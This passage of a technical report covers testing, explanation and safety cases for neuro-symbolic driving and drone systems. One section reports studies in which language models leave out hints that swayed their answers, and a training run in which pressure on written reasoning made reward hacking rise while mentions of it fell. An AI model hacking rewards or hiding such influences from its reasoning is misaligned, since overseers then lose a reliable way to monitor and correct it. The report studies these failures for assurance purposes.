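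Testers can also keep the network's facts and replace the rules, as in the comparison of NeuroSymLand with a version that used deterministic logic. According to *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (2025), an earlier account of the system, both versions reasoned about the same description of the scene, so the difference between 61 and 58 safe choices comes from the rules. Running the original rules on the simulator's true labels would show how many of the 11 unsafe choices the network caused.

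### Feeding the rules wrong concepts

Testers can use fault injection, which means inserting errors at the interface and observing which ones change the car's action. They then don't need to find images that fool the network, or wait for it to make every possible mistake, which would take too long. In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng and colleagues propose a related analysis that follows errors from the sensors through the layers of a driving system.

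In this example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has a green light, and a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead of it. As before, the car receives ten reports a second and needs 15.6 metres to stop. The results below follow from these figures, assuming the brakes respond fully after the usual delay of 0.2 seconds.

| Error fed to the rules | Result |
|---|---|
| False: `pedestrian` is false for ten reports, then true | The car begins its stop at 16.1 m and avoids the person |
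| False: `pedestrian` is false for 11 reports, then true | The car hits the person at about 13 km/h |
| Late: reports are 0.3 s old and carry the time of the image | The rules treat them as expired, and the car slows |
| Late: reports are 0.3 s old but carry the time of arrival | The rules accept them, and the car brakes 4.2 m too late |
| Flickering: `pedestrian` alternates between true and false | The car brakes half the time and needs about 28.5 m to stop |
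| Contradictory: `red_light` and `green_light` are both true, with no pedestrian | The car stops or goes, depending on which rule takes priority |

In this scene, the car can tolerate at most ten missed reports. If the person steps out at 20 metres, the limit is three. The developers can use such results to base the network's requirement on how many missed reports the car can tolerate, rather than on an arbitrary accuracy target.

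The late reports with a wrong timestamp are more worrying than those with the right one, because the contract's expiry rule can't detect them. The car still stops from 30 metres, so a tester who tried only that distance would record a pass, even though the car would hit the person from 17 metres.

Flickering can also defeat a filter that slows the car only after three `unknown` reports in a row. If the reports repeat the pattern "unknown, unknown, false", the car never slows.

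Some errors don't change the system's action. At a red light, a false `pedestrian` has no effect because `red_light` alone stops the car. Testers therefore have to repeat each injected error in every combination of concepts, or they may conclude that an error is harmless when another concept was masking it.

Contradictory facts can be especially troublesome for logical solvers. Kimbrell and colleagues give an example of a constraint that excludes every possible world in which the drone's location is unsafe. If a new fact marks the spot below the hovering drone as unsafe, no possible world remains. Taken literally, the rule would leave the solver with no valid plan just when the drone has to leave. A tester can check for this by changing one fact, and the engineers can then forbid the drone to enter an unsafe place without forbidding it to be in one.

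### From test results to monitor thresholds

Besides logic, a runtime monitor needs numerical thresholds, such as how many `unknown` reports to accept before slowing the car. Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing these thresholds from tests near the point where behaviour becomes unsafe. They stress that the result is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

On an empty road, one report in 100 is `unknown`, so a car that reacted to every such report would slow down about every ten seconds. If these reports occur independently, a monitor that waits for two in a row would slow the car about every 17 minutes, and one that waits for three would slow it about every 28 hours. But glare usually lasts longer than the tenth of a second between reports, so real `unknown` reports tend to come in groups. Even if the monitor waits for three, the interval between false alarms might therefore be minutes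 instead of a day. Tests with low sun would show how long the groups are.

Injecting errors shows how long the car can wait before it is too late, which is the other side of the trade-off. If no threshold satisfies both sides, the engineers have to reduce the car's speed or improve the network. They should confirm the chosen threshold with new scenarios, since it may suit only the tests used to choose it.

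Testers need to record how close each run came to failure, not just whether it passed. Qian and colleagues measured the distance in the image between the chosen landing point and the nearest obstacle, counting only successful landings. NeuroSymLand chose more safe landing points than SegOpticalFlow, but its median distance was smaller, at 120 pixels compared with 159. In the closest fifth of its successes, the obstacle was within 28 pixels, compared with 51 for SegOpticalFlow and 41 for the version of NeuroSymLand with deterministic rules. The success counts alone would not show that the probabilistic rules accept landing points closer to obstacles.

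### The DARPA programme

The largest public effort to test such systems at full scale has been Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selected research teams. According to the programme page, DARPA's *ANSR*, a trustworthy system must, among other things, withstand both realistic and hostile disturbances, and an assurance framework must combine different kinds of evidence about its safety.

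The planned demonstration was a surveillance mission in which an autonomous system maps activity in a dense city without human help. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* reports that the programme made evaluation a separate technical area from algorithm development. US budget documents quoted in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) give the programme $9.6 million for the 2023 financial year, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. The analyst thought the drop in 2026 meant the programme was probably near completion.

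DARPA does not appear to have published failure rates or other overall results from the demonstration. Vanderbilt University, which runs one of the projects, says the field lacks convincing examples at scale. The programme has produced research tools and designs, but apparently it has not yet published any measurement that a certifier could use for a complete system.

### How many clean runs are enough

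Even a perfect test record supports only a limited claim. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3.0 and the upper bound is

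*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This "rule of three" is why 299 images without a mistake were enough to show an error rate below 1%. Civil aviation standards usually require that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

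The published tests of hybrid systems are many orders of magnitude smaller. The drone that completed all five of its tasks could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, calculated with the exact equation because there were so few trials. NeuroSymLand chose safely in 61 of 72 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 75% to 91%. Both calculations generously assume that the researchers drew their scenarios at random from the situations each drone would meet in service.

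Because of that assumption, the number of scenarios also means little by itself. If a car passed all 284 TARGET scenarios, the formula would give an upper bound of about 1%, but that bound would apply only to scenarios like those, not to junctions or hours on the road. Repeating a deterministic simulation adds no evidence, because every run gives the same result. After a software update, the hours driven with the old version are evidence for the new one only if the developers can show that the change doesn't matter.

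### What simulation and structure can add

Simulation lets testers skip the uneventful hours. Suppose a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk appears once in 1,000 hours of driving, and engineers want this situation to cause fewer than one collision in a billion hours. The car must then collide in fewer than one in a million such encounters. Showing that takes about 3 million simulated encounters without a collision, instead of 3 billion hours of driving. If each encounter lasts 30 seconds, they add up to 25,000 hours, which 100 computers running in real time could finish in less than 11 days.

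The saving depends on three assumptions. The first is that the engineers know how often the situation occurs. If it actually occurs once in 100 hours, the collision rate could be ten times higher than they claim. The second is that their list includes every dangerous situation, because the estimate leaves out any that are not on it. The third, and the hardest to justify, is that simulated images cause the network to make the same mistakes as real ones.

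The TARGET experiments give some reason to doubt simulated tests. Students compared 75 of the scenarios with the traffic rules behind them, and in 50 cases they all saw at least a partial match. Among the poorer matches, the researchers found that "wet" roads on some maps looked only shadowed, and that the simulator's data described most broken lane lines as solid. Passing a test on one of these "wet" roads doesn't show that a car can drive in the rain. NeuroSymLand's trials on real computing hardware also used only simulated scenes, in the form of recorded inputs.

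Developers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by collecting real images of a situation, recreating it in the simulator and comparing the network's errors on the two sets. If the network misses 5% of pedestrians at dusk in real images and 1% in simulated ones, the simulated encounters are too easy, and a failure rate based on them is too low. Collecting the hundreds or thousands of real images needed is feasible, but the comparison can't confirm that the simulator matches reality for failures as rare as one in a million.

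A hybrid system is easier to test because its rules don't need statistical testing. A tester can check all nine combinations of the car's concepts, and a verifier can prove the result for larger rule sets. Testers can then inject errors to find which perception mistakes are dangerous and concentrate the remaining tests on those, such as runs of more than three missed reports at close range. A monitor with its own sensors can further reduce the number of trials required, provided its failures are independent of the network's.

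The two halves also rely on the simulator to different degrees. When testers feed concepts directly to the rules, the car's motion and the timing of the reports must be realistic, but a wet road doesn't have to look wet. Engineers can check the motion and timing on a test track in a few days. Evidence about the network depends on how realistic the simulated images are, and there may be few real images of the rarest and most dangerous scenes to compare them with.

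## Choosing explanations and checking that they are faithful

Test results show how often a system fails, but the people who approve, operate or investigate it also need to know why it acts as it does, and each needs a different kind of explanation. A certifier needs to know what the system could do in every case, such as whether a self-driving car could ever keep going after its network has reported a pedestrian. Explaining a single decision can't answer that, so the certifier needs the system's rules and proofs about them. A remote operator needs a short message about what the system is doing now and why. An investigator has weeks to study one past decision and usually wants to know what would have changed it.

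To compare the methods, suppose the one-rule car approaches its junction in clear daylight. A pedestrian is crossing and the light is red. The network gives `pedestrian` a score of 0.92 and `red_light` a score of 0.88. Both are above the 0.5 threshold, so the car stops.

### The rule trace

The cheapest explanation is a record of the steps that led to the action:

1. `pedestrian` = true (score 0.92)
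2. `red_light` = true (score 0.88)
3. `pedestrian` ∨ `red_light` ⇒ stop: the rule fires
4. action = stop

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. Those symbols may even be false, as with the merged network. The trace also exists only if the rules run as a separate program, because a network that learned to avoid breaking the rules has no rule step to record.

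Program code can also make the trace misleading. Most programming languages evaluate "or" from left to right and skip the rest once one condition is true. If the code checks for the pedestrian first, the car never evaluates `red_light` in this scene, and its trace lists only the pedestrian. If a programmer swaps the two conditions, the trace lists only the red light. Both traces accurately record what the program did, but an investigator who reads either one will think the car had only one reason to stop.

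### When either reason would have been enough

A more stable explanation identifies the facts that guarantee the decision, regardless of the order of execution. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that guarantees the result for any values of the other inputs within a stated range, and that loses this guarantee if any input is removed from the set. In the junction scene, `pedestrian` and `red_light` each meet the definition alone. Together they are sufficient but not minimal.

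A solver finds such a reason by trying to drop each fact in turn. It starts with both facts fixed, then frees `red_light` and searches for a case in which the car goes. It finds none while `pedestrian` is true, so it drops `red_light`. It then frees `pedestrian` too, finds that the car can go when both are false, and so keeps `pedestrian` as the reason. If it had started with `pedestrian`, it would have returned `red_light`. A tool that reports only the first reason it finds is therefore as arbitrary as the program that skips conditions. An investigator should ask for all the minimal reasons, although a large rule set can have too many to list.

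The counterpart is a contrastive explanation, the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

| Reported concepts | Action | Minimal sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that reverse the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | stop | `pedestrian` | remove the pedestrian |
| Both | stop | `pedestrian`; or `red_light` | remove both |
| Neither | go | no pedestrian and no red light, together | add either one |

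The last two columns are linked because a change reverses the decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason. When both concepts are true, there are two separate sufficient reasons, so the change must break both.

A common test for causes fails in this case. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines an active cause as an object whose removal would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. For the one-rule car at this junction, the test finds no cause, because the car would still stop if only the pedestrian or only the light were removed. Tests that remove one thing at a time should therefore also remove pairs. With thirty concepts, checking every pair is manageable, but there are also 4,060 groups of three.

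The answer can change if the software combines scores instead of rounding them. In the dusk example, scores of 0.30 and 0.40 gave a combined probability of 0.58, and that version of the car stopped. If either score drops to zero, the probability falls to 0.40 or 0.30 and the car goes, so the two weak reports form one joint reason for stopping. An explanation that lists "pedestrian, red light" without showing how they combine would be the same in both scenes.

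### Maps of influential pixels

Engineers often use a saliency map to explain why the network gave `pedestrian` a score of 0.92. The map marks the parts of the image that most influenced the score. The simplest kind uses gradients. For each pixel, software calculates how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness raises the score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. The software then draws the gradients over the photograph as a heatmap.

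For the junction scene, the map for `pedestrian` should highlight the person, and the map for `red_light` should highlight the signal. If the map for `red_light` highlights the person, the network may have merged the two concepts.

However, a convincing saliency map is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that any map should pass. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. In the second, they trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

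Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which marks coarser regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same with random weights. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An engineer who used either method on the car could get a crisp outline of the pedestrian from a network that can't recognise pedestrians.

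Inspecting maps by eye can miss this problem. In the maps produced by a third method, integrated gradients, a bird from the test image was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Only a numerical comparison that distinguished positive from negative influence showed that the maps from before and after randomisation were unrelated.

Driving systems use object detectors, which also have to locate what they recognise. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tried four map methods on three detectors. They scored how much the maps changed when they randomised the weights, with a higher score for a greater change:

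| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections, but developers should still repeat the test for each combination of detector and method. They should also repeat it for each class of object, because Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the results varied by class too. For the car, this means that a good result for `pedestrian` is no evidence about `red_light`.

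Recent methods can fail the weight test too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that SplitLRP's maps still scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures of similarity to the originals. By contrast, maps for a detector that combines several cameras passed the test in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023).

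#### What passing the test proves

An explanation map should change when the model's weights change, but a map that does so isn't necessarily informative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that random noise maps easily score high on tests for this change, because no two of them are alike.

A more demanding test compares the map with a known cause. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined a digit and a shape in one image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each answer depended on a known object, so the test could check whether the map highlighted that object. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, which suggests that the original verdict depended partly on the images. The car's developers could similarly train a copy of the network on images in which only the traffic light determines the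 label, then check that the map does not highlight the pedestrians. The result would apply directly to the copy, and only by analogy to the network in the car.

Developers can test whether an attribution map is faithful by changing the pixels it marks as important and measuring how the network's score changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the map is faithful, the score should rise quickly. For example, restoring the top 5% of pixels might raise the `pedestrian` score to 0.8, while restoring a random 5% leaves it near 0.1. The deletion test starts from the original image and blurs the pixels in the same order, so the score should fall quickly. Both tests use half-blurred images unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the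 blur itself.

### Concepts inside the network

Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's output. If the map highlights a pedestrian, a reviewer still can't tell from it whether the network responded to legs, a coat or the stripes of the crossing underneath.

Concept-level methods try to supply that answer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) searches for two kinds of minimal set of human-understandable concepts in the network's internal representation of the image. A sufficient set preserves the output when all other concepts are erased, and a contrastive set changes the output when it is erased. For the car's `pedestrian` output, a sufficient set of "legs" and "upright shape" would be reassuring. If the set contained only "striped crossing", developers should expect false alarms at empty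 crossings and missed pedestrians elsewhere. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) combine this idea with heatmaps. They highlight concepts that provably guarantee the classifier's prediction, and no smaller selection of those concepts would be enough.

The concept names need checking again at this level. One approach takes them from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, and maps CLIP's internal representation onto that of the network under study. If CLIP represents "legs" poorly, the explanation will too. A proof that a concept is sufficient applies to the concept as the software represents it, which may differ from what people mean by the word.

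### Proving which pixels were enough

A solver can find a minimal sufficient reason directly at the level of pixels. It lets one pixel vary and uses a network verifier to check whether any variation could change the output. If not, the pixel stays free. After the solver has tried every pixel, those still fixed guarantee the result, for example 2,000 pixels around the pedestrian's legs and shoulders.

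This guarantee is much stronger than a heatmap, but slow to compute. A dashcam image of 240 by 320 pixels needs 76,800 queries if the solver tests each pixel separately. At a tenth of a second per query, that would take over two hours. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports times of around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even though the researchers had trained them to be easy to verify. *FAME* (2026) saves time by using approximate bounds on the network's behaviour. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The approximation may leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation, but FAME can bound how many. These methods are practical for an investigator who has weeks to work, but too slow for an operator.

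The order in which the solver considers pixels also affects the explanation. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that a solver starting at the top left discards the upper pixels first, so most of the explanation ends up at the bottom of the image. They therefore start with dark pixels and those far from the centre, which gives more natural-looking explanations. The proof is equally valid in either order, so how natural an explanation looks partly reflects the researchers' choice.

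### Explaining the rules first

Paul and colleagues also avoid much of the work in hybrid systems by using a layered method. It explains the symbolic decision first and then examines only the network outputs that affected that decision.

In one of their examples, a network reads six handwritten binary digits, and a rule decides whether the first three form a larger number than the last three. The numbers are 000 and 101, so the answer is no. The rule compares

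4*a* + 2*b* + *c* > 4*x* + 2*y* + *z*.

Since *a* is 0, the left side is at most 3, and since *x* is 1, the right side is at least 4. These two digits determine the answer, so the solver can ignore the other four images. It then finds the pixels that make the network read *a* as 0 and *x* as 1.

For the junction scene, the first step returns either `pedestrian` or `red_light`, and the second explains only that output. Investigators who want both reasons have to run the second step twice.

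The researchers tested the method on three kinds of puzzle. In the hardest, a network classifies each cell of a 5-by-5 grid as empty, ghost, player or flag, and a logic program calculates the shortest path from player to flag that avoids the ghosts. To explain the length of the path, the method removes ghosts one at a time and keeps those whose removal would shorten the path. On average, fewer than five of the 25 cells remained in the explanation. The table compares explanations of these puzzles, which have 10,000 pixels each.

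| Method | Average size | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Layered, proved for all possible images | 1,617 pixels | 8 min 13 s |
| Layered, proved for limited changes to the pixels | 1,033 pixels | 10 min 4 s |
| Layered, with an estimate (SHAP) instead of a proof | 1,728 pixels | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 456 pixels | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on a purely neural system | 7,038 pixels | 5 min 14 s |

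SHAP estimates how much each input contributes to a result. When applied to the entire hybrid system, it gave the smallest explanations but took by far the longest. Paul and colleagues say these explanations made no sense because the pixels were scattered over every cell. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. The approach in the third row may be the most useful in practice, because the rule step is still exact and developers give up the proof only for the network.

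The experiments used tiny networks, with one layer of 128 neurons for the grid and two layers of 10 for the digits. The purely neural systems were too large for the researchers to obtain proved explanations in a reasonable time. A full-size driving network would have the same problem.

The method also assumes that each concept comes from a separate input, such as one grid cell, but the car's two concepts come from the same photograph. A set of pixels that guarantees `pedestrian` still guarantees the stop, but it may no longer be minimal, because a smaller set could guarantee that at least one concept is true without showing which. Paul and colleagues planned to relax this assumption and add contrastive explanations, but no direct successor appears to have done so for a camera-based system. FAME and similar tools speed up the network step, but nobody seems to have combined them with the layered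 method.

### Editing the picture

Counterfactual explanations can cover the whole system without a proof. Engineers edit the camera image, run the network and rules again, and compare the actions. In the junction scene, the car should still stop if they only erase the pedestrian or only turn the light green, and it should go if they do both. If it still stops after both edits, something else in the picture is responsible.

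The scores are as informative as the action. If erasing a pedestrian beside a green light lowers the score for `red_light`, the network has confused pedestrians with red lights. With enough recorded data, investigators can use the same procedure to replay an accident.

The edit has to remove all traces of the object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three editing programs using ratings from five people. ObjectClear scored highest, at 4.61 out of 5, partly because it removes shadows and reflections along with the object. The researchers still discarded some edits, such as those where a tail light's red glow remained after the vehicle was removed.

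### Reasons written by a language model

Hybrids built on language models can explain their decisions in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than other explanations but harder to trust. Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models that write a passage of reasoning and then output a path. They kept the images the same and altered the text, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". If the path depends on the stated reason, it should change too. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning the same. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the camera images.

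Of the changes in meaning, reversing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest effect, moving the path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. On the same measure, changes in meaning averaged only 3% for AutoVLA and ORION, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged 16%. These two models depended on having some text in that position, but its content made little difference.

The researchers also checked whether the unaltered paths ended on the side that the text had announced:

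| Model | Test set | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. That may overstate the problem, because a car that nudges around a truck and returns to its lane can end up on either side of where it started. AutoVLA's text nearly always matched its path, yet altering the text hardly changed the path. Both probably follow from the same images, so the text can describe the path accurately without causing it. An auditor who only compares the text with the path would miss this.

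When the researchers erased an object named in the reasoning, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it, which is encouraging. However, the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning.

Other studies of driving models had similar results. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained models with and without different kinds of information. Planning scores barely fell without the written reasoning but fell sharply without data on the car's own motion and route. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the planned paths.

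Language models also leave real influences out of their answers in other fields. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a question and selecting the cases where it changed the answer. Such hints are effective, and in *Lie to Me* (2026) they swayed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 swayed answers from models that write private reasoning before a visible reply:

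| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of swayed answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An investigator who has only the reply would find no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, so developers should store the reasoning as well. However, the researchers searched for keywords, and a model's output can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it.

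Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

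Developers can also apply such pressure accidentally. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this happened to the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. A manufacturer that plans to use a model's reasoning as evidence should ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised that text.

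A hybrid can avoid part of the problem by having a language model write a formula that a solver acts on. The formula is then a cause of the decision, and changing it changes the result. Any prose that the model writes next to the formula has no such link to the action, so engineers should keep the formula and treat the prose as a comment.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. The controlled studies mostly cover ordinary prediction tasks, and their results are mixed.

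Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

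Readable rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) gave people rules that a program had learned for simple two-player games. People played better when the rules were easy enough to apply, but those given harder rules played worse than people who had learned without help.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a plausible reason for the differences. In its maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. By that standard, a camera image with a box around the supposed pedestrian is a good explanation for a remote operator, who can check it at a glance, but a list of several hundred derived facts about a landing site is not.

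No controlled study appears to have tested this with operators of a safety-critical hybrid system. A developer could run one in a simulator by inserting 20 false concepts into 200 decisions and showing the rule trace to only half of the operators. The main measure would be how many of the 20 errors each group catches. Operators' reported trust in the system would be a poor substitute, because the earlier experiments suggest that an explanation can raise acceptance without improving judgement.

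### Readable models or explanations afterwards

Some researchers conclude that nobody should rely on explanations added to a model afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which. She adds that for data with meaningful columns, such as medical records, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.

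The philosopher Alex John London replied to such demands in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials had shown that they worked. On this view, an opaque model with well-tested accuracy can be a better choice than a readable but less accurate one. Marra and colleagues take a middle position. They value explanations for diagnosing failures and judging when to rely on a system, but consider them optional where people already have enough reason to trust it.

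Rudin's argument is strongest for the symbolic half of a hybrid, where a readable model already exists and its trace takes almost no extra work to produce. It is much harder to apply to camera images, because nobody has written readable rules that recognise pedestrians as well as a network does. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) proposes a compromise in which symbols serve as readable checkpoints between opaque steps. The car's two concepts are checkpoints of this kind only if their names are accurate.

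How faithful an explanation of the network needs to be depends largely on how it is used. If an engineer uses a pixel map to decide which images to collect next, an error in the map does little harm, because retesting the network will show whether the new images helped. An assessor who accepts the same map as evidence that the network recognises pedestrians has no such check, and should ask for tests on labelled images instead.

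## Assembling the safety case and having it audited

An assessor may have tests on labelled images, proofs about the rules and explanations of single decisions, and still not know whether they show that the car is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects this evidence. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each one has evidence that bears on it directly. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600 if every claim has evidence based on objective data.

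Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format with boxes for claims, evidence, and the strategies that divide claims into smaller ones. Boxes at the side hold the context and assumptions. A reviewer should read these as closely as the evidence, because a claim can fail if any of its assumptions is false.

### A method for the learned component

The best-known method for building such an argument about a trained network is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021. The current version, described in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), has six stages, each with a template that developers fill in to produce part of the argument. The paper's example is a network that detects stop signs.

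| Stage | What the developers show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the network | Detect any stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, place it within 1.2 m, and report false signs in under 1% of frames |
| Requirements | The same demands in terms a test can measure | A detection score of at least 0.90 out of 1, including in rain, fog and glare |
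| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| Learning | The choice of model and training is suitable | A log of each decision, and a comparison of candidate networks |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on data the developers haven't used | Extra images of half-hidden signs in fog and low light, and a proof for limited fog |
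| Deployment | The requirements still hold in the vehicle | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

The requirement covers "any stop sign", so the 95% recognition rate has to hold for each sign separately. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that recognises 19 signs in every frame and never recognises the twentieth still scores 95%.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system much like the one-rule car. AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence for one component. Others have used it for a wildfire alarm and for software that recommends sepsis treatment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning.

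AMLAS covers the network and its place in the system. Paterson and colleagues want developers to combine it with guidance on the wider system, such as ISO 21448. Paterson and colleagues also leave neuro-symbolic reasoning to future work, so developers of a hybrid system have to write the claims about the rules and the interface themselves.

### Claims for the one-rule car

The top claim might be that, within its operational design domain, the car stops in time for pedestrians and red lights, with a failure rate the authority accepts. Four claims support it.

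| Claim | Supporting evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Tests of all nine combinations of concepts; a review against traffic law and the list of hazards | The rules omit a hazard, such as a cyclist |
| The concepts are right within the operational design domain | An AMLAS argument, with labelled images for each combination of concepts and each kind of lighting | The images include no pedestrians at green lights, so the network may have merged the two concepts |
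| The interface preserves the concepts | A proof that the code never turns `unknown` into false or uses an expired report; injected errors | Some reports carry the time of arrival instead of the time of the image |
| The fallback works | A proof of the stopping distance; track tests; tests of the monitor in scenes where the network fails | The monitor uses the same camera as the network, or the road is wet |

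The monitor triggers braking at 17.0 metres because the calculation assumes a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared. If a wet road limits the tyres to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs to start braking at a reported distance of 23.5 metres.

For each step of the tree, a reviewer can ask whether all the lower claims could be true and the upper one still false. Here, that could happen if the brakes failed or the car left its operational design domain without detecting it. The developers need to add a claim about each possibility.

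### Why the evidence does not add up

A proof holds under assumptions, a test measures how often the system behaves correctly, and an explanation gives a reason for a decision. The AMLAS templates reflect part of this difference by setting separate conditions for tests and proofs. For test results to count, the test data must be adequate and the test computer must resemble the one in the vehicle. A proof counts only if the formula expresses the requirement's meaning and the mathematical model matches the network and its surroundings.

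Suppose the car's developers want to bound the chance that the car fails to stop in an encounter with a pedestrian, ignoring the fallback. The interface code is proved correct as long as reports carry the right time, but logs suggest that about one encounter in 2,000 breaks that assumption, so the developers allow 0.05% for this failure despite the proof. The network never missed a pedestrian in 299 test encounters, so its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Adding the two figures, by the union bound, gives a total bound of 1.05%.

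That figure is less reliable than it looks. Both parts must describe the same kind of encounter, and the 95% refers to uncertainty in the estimate, not the chance of an accident. Confidence in the whole case also falls as the number of claims grows. If four claims each rest on a test at 95% confidence, the confidence that all four are true may be as low as 80%.

An explanation does not enter the sum, but it can give reason to doubt it. If a faithful saliency map shows that the network responds to the stripes of a crossing, the 1% figure still describes the tested encounters but is weak evidence about roads without crossings. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work by Jia and others that includes explanations as evidence in clinical safety cases. Explanations are most useful in such cases when they help a reviewer decide where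 to test next.

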